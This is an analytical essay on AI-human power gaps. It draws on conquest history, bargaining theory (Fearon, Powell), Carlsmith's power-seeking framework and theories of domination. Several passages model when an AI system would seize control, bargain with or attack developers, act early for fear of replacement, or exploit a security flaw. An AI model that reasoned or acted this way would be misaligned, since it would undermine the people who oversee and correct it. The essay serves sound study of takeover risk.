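In his model, as Heley (2022) sets it out in a reconstruction of the paper, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Production determines the total income available, and fighting determines how the two sides split it. In the simplest version, income is the sum of what both sides put into production. Suppose one side starts with 200 units and the other with 50, and each chooses its best response to the other. If the ratio form decides the shares, the results are:

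| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side spends on fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 50 | 76 | 62 |
| 2 | 76 | 50 | 87 | 38 |
| 4 | 76 | 50 | 104 | 19 |

The poorer side always puts all its resources into fighting, and the richer side never puts in more than two-fifths of its own. A fourfold advantage in resources becomes an income advantage of only about 1.2 to 1 when m is 1, but about 5.5 to 1 when m is 4. This matches Hirshleifer's general conclusion that the richer side improves its relative position only if the conflict is decisive enough.

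Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) found support for the paradox in laboratory experiments. Their historical example is Vietnam, where a small nation defeated a much larger one. It fits the model well because the war mattered far more to the Vietnamese than to most Americans.

People facing a more capable AI system could benefit from the paradox if they noticed the conflict in time and could turn their other resources into resistance. Gorillas can't do this, because a gorilla that foraged less could not use the spare time to influence a decision about logging. The paradox also assumes that the stronger side would rather be doing something else. An AI system that needed little upkeep and whose goal required control might put nearly all its resources into the struggle too.

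### Three conquests

Past conquests give a rough idea of how large an advantage has to be to decide who gets their way. In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he had defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him for months. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, even though some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

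Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that these men won with technology and cunning that were "better but not that much better" than their opponents'. The Spaniards' armour did not make them invulnerable, and their gunpowder was limited. They knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves; Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might not need godlike technology to take over the world, especially if it could recruit people to its side. He imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers end up in charge.

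Lanchester's law shows how much Cortés depended on recruiting allies. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo puts the Aztec force at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Without allies, each Spaniard would have had to be at least 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match the Aztec army. With them, the armies may have been about the same size, and horses, steel and a small fleet on the lake could have given Cortés the advantage.

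Historians have emphasised the role of the allies. Matthew Restall argues that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Sharman (2019) argues in *Empires of the weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, European deference to strong states in Asia and Africa, and control of seas that most land-based states didn't care to contest. An earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, argues that the innovations usually credited with European success were missing from the overseas expeditions.

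Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived and helped start a civil war over the succession. By some estimates, it killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population. Kokotajlo replied that even a 90 percent loss would have left the Spaniards hugely outnumbered. A critic answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90 percent. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, though he took ports rather than whole empires.

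Kokotajlo then wrote down predictions, read a long nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests, and published the results in *predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020). Cortés had controlled Mexico through its captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease also ravaged his allies. Kokotajlo judged that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 percent. Information also mattered. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, whereas the Incas knew nothing of the Aztecs' defeat, and the Inca emperor's men walked unarmed into Pizarro's ambush.

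A commenter objected that a book from the 1830s was a poor guide, and described the Aztec and Inca empires as fairly new and hugely unpopular, which made allies easy to find. The Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were more fragmented, and the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. Kokotajlo's three conquests show that a small force can win with a modest advantage, but he chose them from among the successes, so they are little help in estimating how often one would.

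Alliances explain how the Aztecs lost, but they don't explain as well why the Spaniards ended up ruling their own allies, in breach of their treaties. Smallpox may be part of the answer, since it killed both the Aztecs and the Spaniards' allies but largely spared the Spaniards. Kokotajlo's points about cunning and experience may be another part. A small group whose support decides an even war can also bargain for far more than its numbers suggest, just as the shareholder with one vote in a hundred has as much power as the one with 49.

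### How large a lead would be decisive?

Kokotajlo disputes the view that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world, requires more power than the rest of the world combined. In a later review of his essay, he calls the reasoning behind this view "The China Argument", which holds that because China is far more capable than any one person but can't take over the world, an AI system would have to be far more capable than China to do so. He thinks this reasoning is wrong about how conquests work. He also criticises Carlsmith for giving a power-seeking AI system only a 40 percent chance of taking over even if it has already escaped and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

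In the ratio form, having slightly more strength than everyone else combined gives only slightly better than even odds. To be confident of winning a single contest against a united opposition, the leader needs a larger advantage:

| Decisiveness (m) | Advantage needed for a 95% chance | Advantage needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.4 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

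If strength doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, a lead of about four months would make the leader 2.1 times as strong as a single rival, and a lead of about 15 months would make it 19 times as strong. Nobody has shown that time horizons measure strength in a conflict, so these leads only illustrate how much m matters.

But opponents may not unite. Under Lanchester's square law, an army of 1,000 could defeat 99 armies of 100 equally good soldiers, one after another, and still have 100 soldiers left. If those 9,900 opponents fought together, they would win, losing only about 50. Whether the larger army has a decisive advantage therefore depends on whether its opponents unite. This supports Kokotajlo's objection to the China argument, but it also means that no fixed ratio of capabilities makes a lead decisive.

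A leader also has to turn its lead into control before rivals copy its methods, and it may hesitate if it isn't sure of winning. Rivals who see the attempt coming have a reason to join forces against it. The Aztecs' neighbours lacked that reason because they saw the Spaniards mainly as useful allies.

### What greater ability cannot buy

A plan is more likely to fail when it has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose an AI system has a 94 percent chance of winning each of ten separate contests, and its plan fails if it loses any of them. The plan succeeds only about 55 percent of the time. With a 67 percent chance in each contest, it succeeds less than 2 percent of the time. A weaker side that needs only one win has about a 45 percent chance of getting it in ten attempts, even if it wins each contest only 6 percent of the time. Supervisors who have to catch every attempt at sabotage also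 need to win every time, and research suggests that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability widens.

Some things are also hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, and detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. If errors double every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a forecast by only ten days. The human brain may be partly chaotic too, which would make it hard to plan a person's behaviour far in advance. But an agent that can keep intervening relies less on long forecasts. For example, a good pinball player can keep the ball within reach of her flippers even though she can't predict the whole game.

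Physical work sets another limit. If a project takes ten months to design and ten months to build, an AI system that designs 100 times as fast cuts the total from 20 months to just over ten. Any further improvement in design would save at most three days. Building could speed up once robots did more of it, but processes such as concrete setting and crops growing would still take time.

In some tasks there is little room to improve on human skill. Two people who know noughts and crosses well will always draw, and a superintelligent player could do no better against either of them. Such contests give the weaker side some protection, provided the stronger side can't choose a different contest.

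### A measured advantage in persuasion

People have practised persuasion for thousands of years, so the best human persuaders might already be close to the limit of what is possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a non-political conversation.

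| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Although the difference in average effect was modest, none of the 318 estimates for individual human performances was higher than the AI's average.

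The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per message and began its reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A persuader who can make claims faster than anyone can check them therefore has an advantage whether or not the claims are true.

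In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI had clearly been more persuasive at first, but it had not gained lasting control over what people thought.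 Its remaining lead of 1.5 points could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters, and repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading.

Reaching those voters could be harder than persuading them. Messaging services can block unknown senders, and people may trust a friend more than a stranger who offers 37 facts. The experiments involved strangers, and the researchers had to pay people for their attention during the policy conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

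## Why a strong agent may bargain with equals and not with the weak

A company that expects to win a lawsuit often settles anyway, because a trial costs money whoever wins. An AI system strong enough to defeat people might make a deal with them for a similar reason, if fighting them would use up resources even in victory. The terms people could get would depend on how well they could fight and how much the AI would lose by fighting them.

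### The bargaining model

Political scientists know this problem as a puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things, so two states could both do better by agreeing beforehand on how to divide whatever they dispute. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the point with a prize worth 1, which two sides, A and B, can either divide or fight over. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. A can therefore expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

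p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and a war would cost each side 0.2. A expects 0.4 from fighting and B expects 0.2, so both gain from any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8. The table shows what happens as A gets stronger:

| A's chance of winning | War's cost to A | War's cost to B | A's share in a peaceful deal | Most that B can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
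| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.22 |

A wide gap doesn't make war inevitable. In the third row, both sides would still prefer a split of 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B to fighting. But those terms are close to total surrender for B, a problem that counting only wars would miss.

The most B can get is (1 − p) + c_A, which is B's chance of winning plus the damage a war would do to A. B is just as likely to lose in the last row as in the third, but it can get more than five times as much because a war would do A more damage.

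Fearon measures these costs relative to what the sides stand to gain. If a war would cost A 10 units, c_A is 0.2 when the prize is worth 50 and 0.02 when it is worth 500. A weak agent is therefore safer when it holds little that the strong one wants. An AI system that could use almost unlimited land and energy would value the prize highly, so the same resistance would deter it less.

Fearon suggests that a weak side, such as a small state or group, may also choose to fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. His examples are Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. This strategy works only if the weak side survives to benefit from its reputation.

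### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Thomas Hobbes and David Hume had reached a similar conclusion without the algebra. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. For Hobbes, this equality makes life without a government dangerous, since everyone has reason to fear everyone else. It also gives everyone a reason to accept common rules, but a person whom nobody could hurt would not have that reason.

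Hume described the unequal case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would place no restraint on how people treated them, and the creatures could own no property. In the model, the creatures' share has two parts, their chance of winning and the losses a fight would cause the other side, and both are zero.

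Hume added that Europeans, because of their great superiority over American Indians, had been tempted to imagine themselves in this position and to throw off all restraints of justice. His example shows that the stronger side judges how wide the gap is and may exaggerate it, which is a further danger for the weaker side. He also thought that men together were strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance. Weaker parties may therefore do better against a divided opponent than their own strength would suggest.

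A strong agent may also give the weak "gentle usage" because it cares about them. Fearon's model assumes that neither side cares about the other, so it describes only the least that a strong agent would concede out of self-interest. An AI system that valued people's welfare could give them far more than they could insist on.

### Why the two sides may fail to agree

If a deal is always available, wars need some other explanation. Fearon argues that they can happen because each side knows things it has reason to hide. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. If Russia's estimate was 95 percent, the two estimates added up to 145 percent, and no split could have satisfied both sides unless the war's combined costs exceeded 45 percent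 of the value of what was at stake. Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

An AI system that had found a way past its developers' security would be in a similar position. It could prove its strength only by showing them the flaw, which they would then fix.

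Some disputes also seem to be over things that can't be divided. A developer either shuts a system down or does not, just as only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that many issues are really indivisible, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. A developer could likewise compromise by storing a system's files and promising to run it again later, but the system would need a reason to believe the promise.

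Fearon uses two gunslingers to explain the problem of trust. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings do not help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other once may not live to retaliate.

Between states, an advantage from striking first has the same effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.6 of the prize, and B only if A gets at most 0.5, so no split satisfies both. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, since European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first but had still lived at peace with the same weapons. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a deal and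 makes other problems harder to solve.

### When power is shifting

Robert Powell, another political scientist, thinks missing information can't explain some important wars. Britain grew more certain during 1939 of what Hitler wanted, and this made it less willing to give way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that many wars begin because power is about to shift and the side gaining power cannot credibly promise to be generous later.

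In his version of the model, the prize produces one unit of benefits in every round, and a war permanently destroys a fraction d of them. The rising side's chance of winning will go up by D before the next round and then stay there. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now when

D × (1 − d) > d

Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of defeating an AI system today but will have only 30 percent next round, and a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. Fighting now gives people an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round. If they wait, the AI system can expect 0.56 from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves people 0.44 each round from then on. The most the system can offer them for waiting is all of this round's benefits, and even then, by the fifth round people would have received more in total from fighting. Here D, the drop in people's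 chance of winning, is 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is greater than 0.2, the share of the benefits a war would destroy.

Both sides would prefer a lasting deal that gave people, say, 0.6. The AI system would agree to it today, but it could demand more in the next round. People know this, so they attack while they can. For a developer, attacking might mean switching the system off. If that destroyed only 2 percent of the benefits, a shift of slightly more than two percentage points would justify it.

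The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose an AI system starts half as strong as the people opposing it, its strength doubles every 3.6 months while theirs stays the same, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. Over a year, the system's chance would rise from 33 to 83 percent. If the sides could negotiate only once a year, this 50-point jump would be twice what the condition requires when a war destroys a fifth of the benefits. If they could renegotiate every 3.6 months, no single step would exceed 17 points, and the condition would never hold. Slower progress and faster institutions would therefore both make a preventive attack less likely, but people could still gradually lose most of their share.

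The model predicts that the rising side will keep quiet and wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak but rising states do sometimes start wars, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. An AI system that expected to become stronger might also act early, for example if it feared that its developers would soon replace it. Commitment problems also don't always last until one side is destroyed. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon points out that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if neither side could ever trust the other.

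Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power, which is that guarding against an opponent uses up resources every year. If a strong agent spends 2 percent of its yearly output guarding against a weak one, after ten years it will have spent as much as it would on a single war that takes 20 percent of a year's output. A weak party that would remain a nuisance indefinitely may therefore be in more danger than the resources needed for a war suggest.

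### When seizing control is worth the risk

Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an AI system would choose to take control only if it had some use for power and judged its best plan for taking control to be better than its best alternative.

Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to live abroad under a new identity. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she objects to lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how much she likes her current job and salary.

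With a number for each of these, a system would try to take control if

q × V + (1 − q) × F > S

Here q is its chance of success. V is the value it places on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing along the way. F is the value of trying and failing, and S is the value of its best peaceful alternative. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure −20:

| Value of the best peaceful alternative | Chance of success needed |
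|---|---|
| 90 | 92% |
| 60 | 67% |
| 5 | 21% |

Developers can therefore make an attempt less attractive without giving a system perfect values, by making success less likely or by giving the system more of what it wants if it cooperates. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies reduce both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

A very large gap in capability weakens most of these protections at once. If success is nearly certain, the system can ignore how bad failure would be. If it has many routes to control, it can probably find one that involves nothing it objects to. It can also avoid routes that would damage what it wants. Carlsmith contrasts taking over a flourishing kingdom with taking over one the conqueror has had to destroy with nuclear weapons. With a 99.9 percent chance of success, the attempt in the table is worth 99.88, so the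 system would prefer it even to a peaceful alternative worth 90.

Even then, a system could have reasons to stay peaceful. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the coming week with family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world might let them check endlessly that the paperclip exists, but it would keep them away from home for a month. Someone who has promised to fetch a coffee within five minutes has no use for a plan that takes longer. The classic arguments for AI risk often assume that AI systems will care about the whole future, which Carlsmith considers a weak point.

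A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* is more pessimistic. The commenter expects such systems to place almost no value on the peaceful alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with people's and the two sides could not make binding agreements to share. With S at zero, a 17 percent chance of success would be enough in the example. The disagreement is partly about Powell's problem, since an offer to share the future is worth little to a system that expects people to go back on it.

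Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which fits Carlsmith's framework. An agent that otherwise has very little influence might accept large sacrifices or risks to get such power. The prediction is much weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking it is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

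Under the k/(k + 1) formula for POWER, where k is the number of states an agent can choose among, absolute power in a world with nine possible states is worth 0.9 on average. A bystander who gets one state at random can expect 0.5, while an agent able to choose among four of the states can expect 0.8. If a failed attempt at absolute power is worth nothing, the average bystander should try if its chance of success is above 56 percent, but the agent with four options should wait until its chance is above 89 percent, because it has more to lose.

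This suggests dividing power among many AI systems so that none of them comes close to controlling everything. Carlsmith thinks this might well prevent a single system from gaining a decisive advantage, because slightly weaker systems would already be helping with security and oversight. But people would then depend on those systems. Two AI systems that could badly hurt each other would have good reason to make a deal, and neither would need to offer people much to get them to join. But each system would find such a deal less attractive because it would have to share the proceeds. Systems trained in different ways may also be less likely to go wrong together.

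### The middle range

An AI system has reason to control people if it needs their labour or fears what they might do. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the middle range of capability, in which a system has these reasons and can also overpower people. A more capable system would have less reason to control people, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from their resistance.

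If capabilities improve fairly continuously, AI systems should at some point pass through a range in which they can control humanity but still need it. Bales also considers that this range may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be able to manage without it. Uneven abilities make the range more plausible. For example, a system could be excellent at hacking and strategy but still need people to repair power lines.

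A system that outgrew the range might leave people alone, especially if its goals were modest, but it would also lose a reason to keep them safe. In the bargaining model, a war that kills useful workers hurts the winner too, so their usefulness gives them some bargaining power. Once they are no longer useful, the winner loses less by fighting (c_A falls), and the most they can get falls as well.

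Force is not always the best way for an AI system to use people's labour, because people would probably retaliate by trying to shut the system down, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several systems were competing for power, people could also ally with some against others. They could then matter more than their own strength suggests, as long as their allies still wanted their help.

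### Chimpanzees and wars

Evidence from animals supports the idea that attacks happen when the attackers risk little. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014), Wilson and colleagues compiled records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, 58 of them directly observed, and one suspected killing by bonobos. About two-thirds of the killings were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims by 8 to 1. Killing rates were unrelated to how much people had disturbed the animals.

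At odds of 8 to 1, each attacker runs very little risk. But that figure covers only attacks that ended in a death, so it doesn't show how often a large group met a lone stranger and let it go. Bonobo groups must sometimes outnumber a stranger too, yet they hardly ever seem to kill. A gap in strength makes killing less risky for the stronger side, but something else has to make that side want to kill.

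Wars between states seem to show the opposite pattern. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the political scientist Stuart Bremer studied pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger than the other, though whether they were neighbours mattered more. A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory (1958) holds that the most dangerous time is when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the dominant one. If this is right, equal power does not reliably prevent war.

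Part of the difference is that states can make concessions, while a lone chimpanzee has nothing to offer that its attackers would accept in place of its life. A small state that gives up a province to avoid an invasion does not appear in a list of wars, so Bremer's finding that inequality goes with fewer wars is what the bargaining model predicts if weak states usually give in. The finding doesn't show that the weaker states got good terms.

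The evidence for power transition theory is also hard to separate from Powell's argument. A state that overtakes another must pass through equality on the way, so wars near that point could come from the equality itself, from the speed of the change, or from a disagreement about who is now stronger. For AI, this means that the risk of open conflict might be highest while people and AI systems are fairly evenly matched, and the risk of losing everything without a fight might be highest later. (Whether it wrongs people to live peacefully at another's mercy is a separate question.)

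### Trade between unequals

Trade gives more reason for hope, because both parties can gain from it even when one is much stronger. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making such trade possible by giving advanced AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have.

They argue that present law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. A company owns its AI systems and has every reason to replace one that shares 40 percent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 percent. The system has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. The threat of legal punishment would hardly deter a system that already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more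 capable.

Salib and Goldstein describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace than at war. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore gets 4 instead of 3 by attacking a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 by attacking an opponent that also attacks.

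If peace also allows trade worth 2 to each side, keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent is worth 5, more than the 4 from attacking. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the destroyed side could not sue, but smaller contracts could work. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might give an AI system computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Billions of such exchanges could make continuing the relationship worth more than winning a war.

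Trade does not entirely remove the danger. In the example, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side needs to believe that the other will stay peaceful. Peace also depends more on what the stronger side gains from trade than on what the weaker side gains. If the AI system gained only 0.5 from trade, it would get 3.5 from peace and 4 from a successful attack, however much people gained. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are no panacea.

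Their case for lasting trade relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that people can have something worth selling even if AI systems are better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The system gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the person does a repair in exchange for five designs, both are better off.

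Comparative advantage guarantees some price at which both gain, but not a living wage. If the person needs six designs' worth of food for each hour of work, a price of five isn't enough, even though trading is better than not trading. The price could also fall, because an AI system's time is valuable only while it is scarce, and developers can run more copies of a model if they have enough computing power. If another copy could do the repair for the price of two designs, nobody would pay a person five.

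The principle also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose the energy that supports the person for an hour could instead run a copy of the AI system that produces 12 designs. Trading for a repair gains the system at most nine designs, since it saves 10 and must give the person at least one. Taking the energy would gain it 12. Comparative advantage still holds, but it no longer protects the person. Only law, the system's own values or what it would lose in a fight could do that, and a court can enforce property rights only against parties it can compel.

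Bales cites 2008 research by Martin and colleagues, which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely. But they also found that trading with many countries can make war with any one of them more likely, because each partner is easier to replace. AI systems that could trade with one another would similarly depend less on people. In a world with many AI systems, people might therefore have more possible allies but be less valuable as trading partners.

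What people sell to an AI system matters too. Computing power is useful for the system's own projects, but it may also make the system stronger in the next negotiation. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that gives its owner a military advantage. As long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, they never fight. The stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and each time the weaker one gives up just enough that fighting would have been no better.

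## Domination by AI systems and by the people who control them

Bargaining theory suggests that a weak party can often live in peace with a much stronger one by giving way whenever the stronger one insists. Some political philosophers think such a peace still takes away the weaker party's freedom. Their theory of domination explains what could be wrong with living at the mercy of an AI system, or of the people who control it, even if nobody is harmed.

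### The kindly master

A slave owner may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes but happens to leave them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains why Philip Pettit and other "republicans" (named after an old tradition of thought about self-government, not the American party) deny that his restraint makes the slaves free. For Pettit, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The master has this capacity, so he dominates his slaves whether or not he uses it. On the view that republicans reject, freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, so his slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns how to keep him in a good mood becomes freer still.

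The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. Britain taxed its American colonies lightly, but Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the power to make the colonists pay one penny was also the power to make them pay "the last penny they have". A colony that wins independence may get a government that passes more laws than the empire did, but republicans would still say that its people had become freer. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes this freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

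### What domination requires besides a gap

Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. This involves three conditions: one side has more power than the other, the weaker side is dependent, meaning that it could not leave without unreasonable hardship, and nothing reliably constrains how the stronger side uses its power.

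| Relationship | Dependence | Imbalance of power | Lack of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper and a large supermarket with rivals next door | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patient and a surgeon who answers to the courts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two islanders who could each sink the other's only boat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Miners and the owner of a remote town without law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the miners meet all three conditions. The surgeon may be further ahead of the patient in skill and knowledge than the mine owner is of the miners, so the size of the gap doesn't by itself determine whether there is domination. The miners would also have remedies other than becoming as strong as the owner. A road out of town would make them less dependent on him, and a court would constrain him.

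Philosophers disagree about whether domination requires an imbalance of power as well as exposure to another's whims. Each islander is exposed to the other's whims, but MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that this isn't enough, and that dropping the requirement of unequal power would force radical changes in how people think about domination.

They also disagree about what constrains power in the right way. Lovett thinks effective rules that everyone concerned knows about are enough, while Pettit thinks the people under the power must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can then refuse her a drink when she asks, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. An AI company that published rules for its models and had no way to break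 them might meet Lovett's standard, but it wouldn't meet Pettit's unless the people affected had a say in the rules. A company that could rewrite its rules whenever it liked wouldn't meet either standard.

People who use today's AI products can often switch to another company, and governments can fine AI companies. A much larger gap in capability could remove these protections. A system that could outwit any regulator would face no effective constraint, and nobody could easily leave a society whose food and electricity depended on that system. A gap in capability is only one of the conditions for domination, but a large enough gap could bring about the others.

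### Would a friendly superintelligence still be a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many AI safety researchers hope to do better by building systems that reliably care about people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if this worked. By assumption, a superintelligence could get around any limit people placed on it, so only its own wishes would stop it from harming them. A well-treated dog is in the same position, because it has the run of the house only as long as its owner allows.

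Sparrow argues that it isn't enough for a superintelligence to ask people what they want before it acts. Citizens can remove a government that fails to convince them, but they couldn't remove a superintelligence that stopped listening. Even while it listened, they would have reason to flatter it in case it changed its mind. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

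Bales agrees that AI systems would probably have this kind of unused power over people if they were capable enough and ran the economy and the armed forces. He mentions one exception, in which some systems cared about people and others didn't. The systems that cared might build institutions that limited what any AI system could do to people. These limits would be a real check on each system, though people would depend on the systems that enforced them.

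Whether an AI system dominates people depends largely on whether it is unable to harm them or just doesn't want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, Pettit allows that an inner barrier could reduce domination if it disabled someone in the way a deep-seated neurosis does. An AI system that could never consider harming people might have such a barrier. Sparrow doubts that people could build such limits into a superintelligence, and isn't sure that a system with them would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also make it harder to correct a mistake about people's interests. And whoever designed the barrier would have had a great deal of power over everyone else.

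In *Super-AI*, another philosopher, Morgan Luck of Charles Sturt University, considers a superintelligence with almost godlike benevolence. Luck says that if it "would seek to optimise our freedom", its rule might be bad for other reasons but would not leave people less free. It might stop people from enslaving one another and otherwise leave them alone. A republican would still call it a master, even if they accepted that people were better off with it than with many cruel masters.

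### Is the probability of interference all that matters?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that domination is a separate evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view as saying that talk about domination is an obscure way of talking about how secure people are from interference. On this view, a kindly master's power matters according to how likely he is to use it against his slaves.

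Even a friendly superintelligence might not be safe enough. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on people each year, the chance over a century would be about 10 percent. If researchers could show that the risk was negligible, Carter and Kramer's objection would imply that people's freedom was secure, while Pettit would say that they still had a master.

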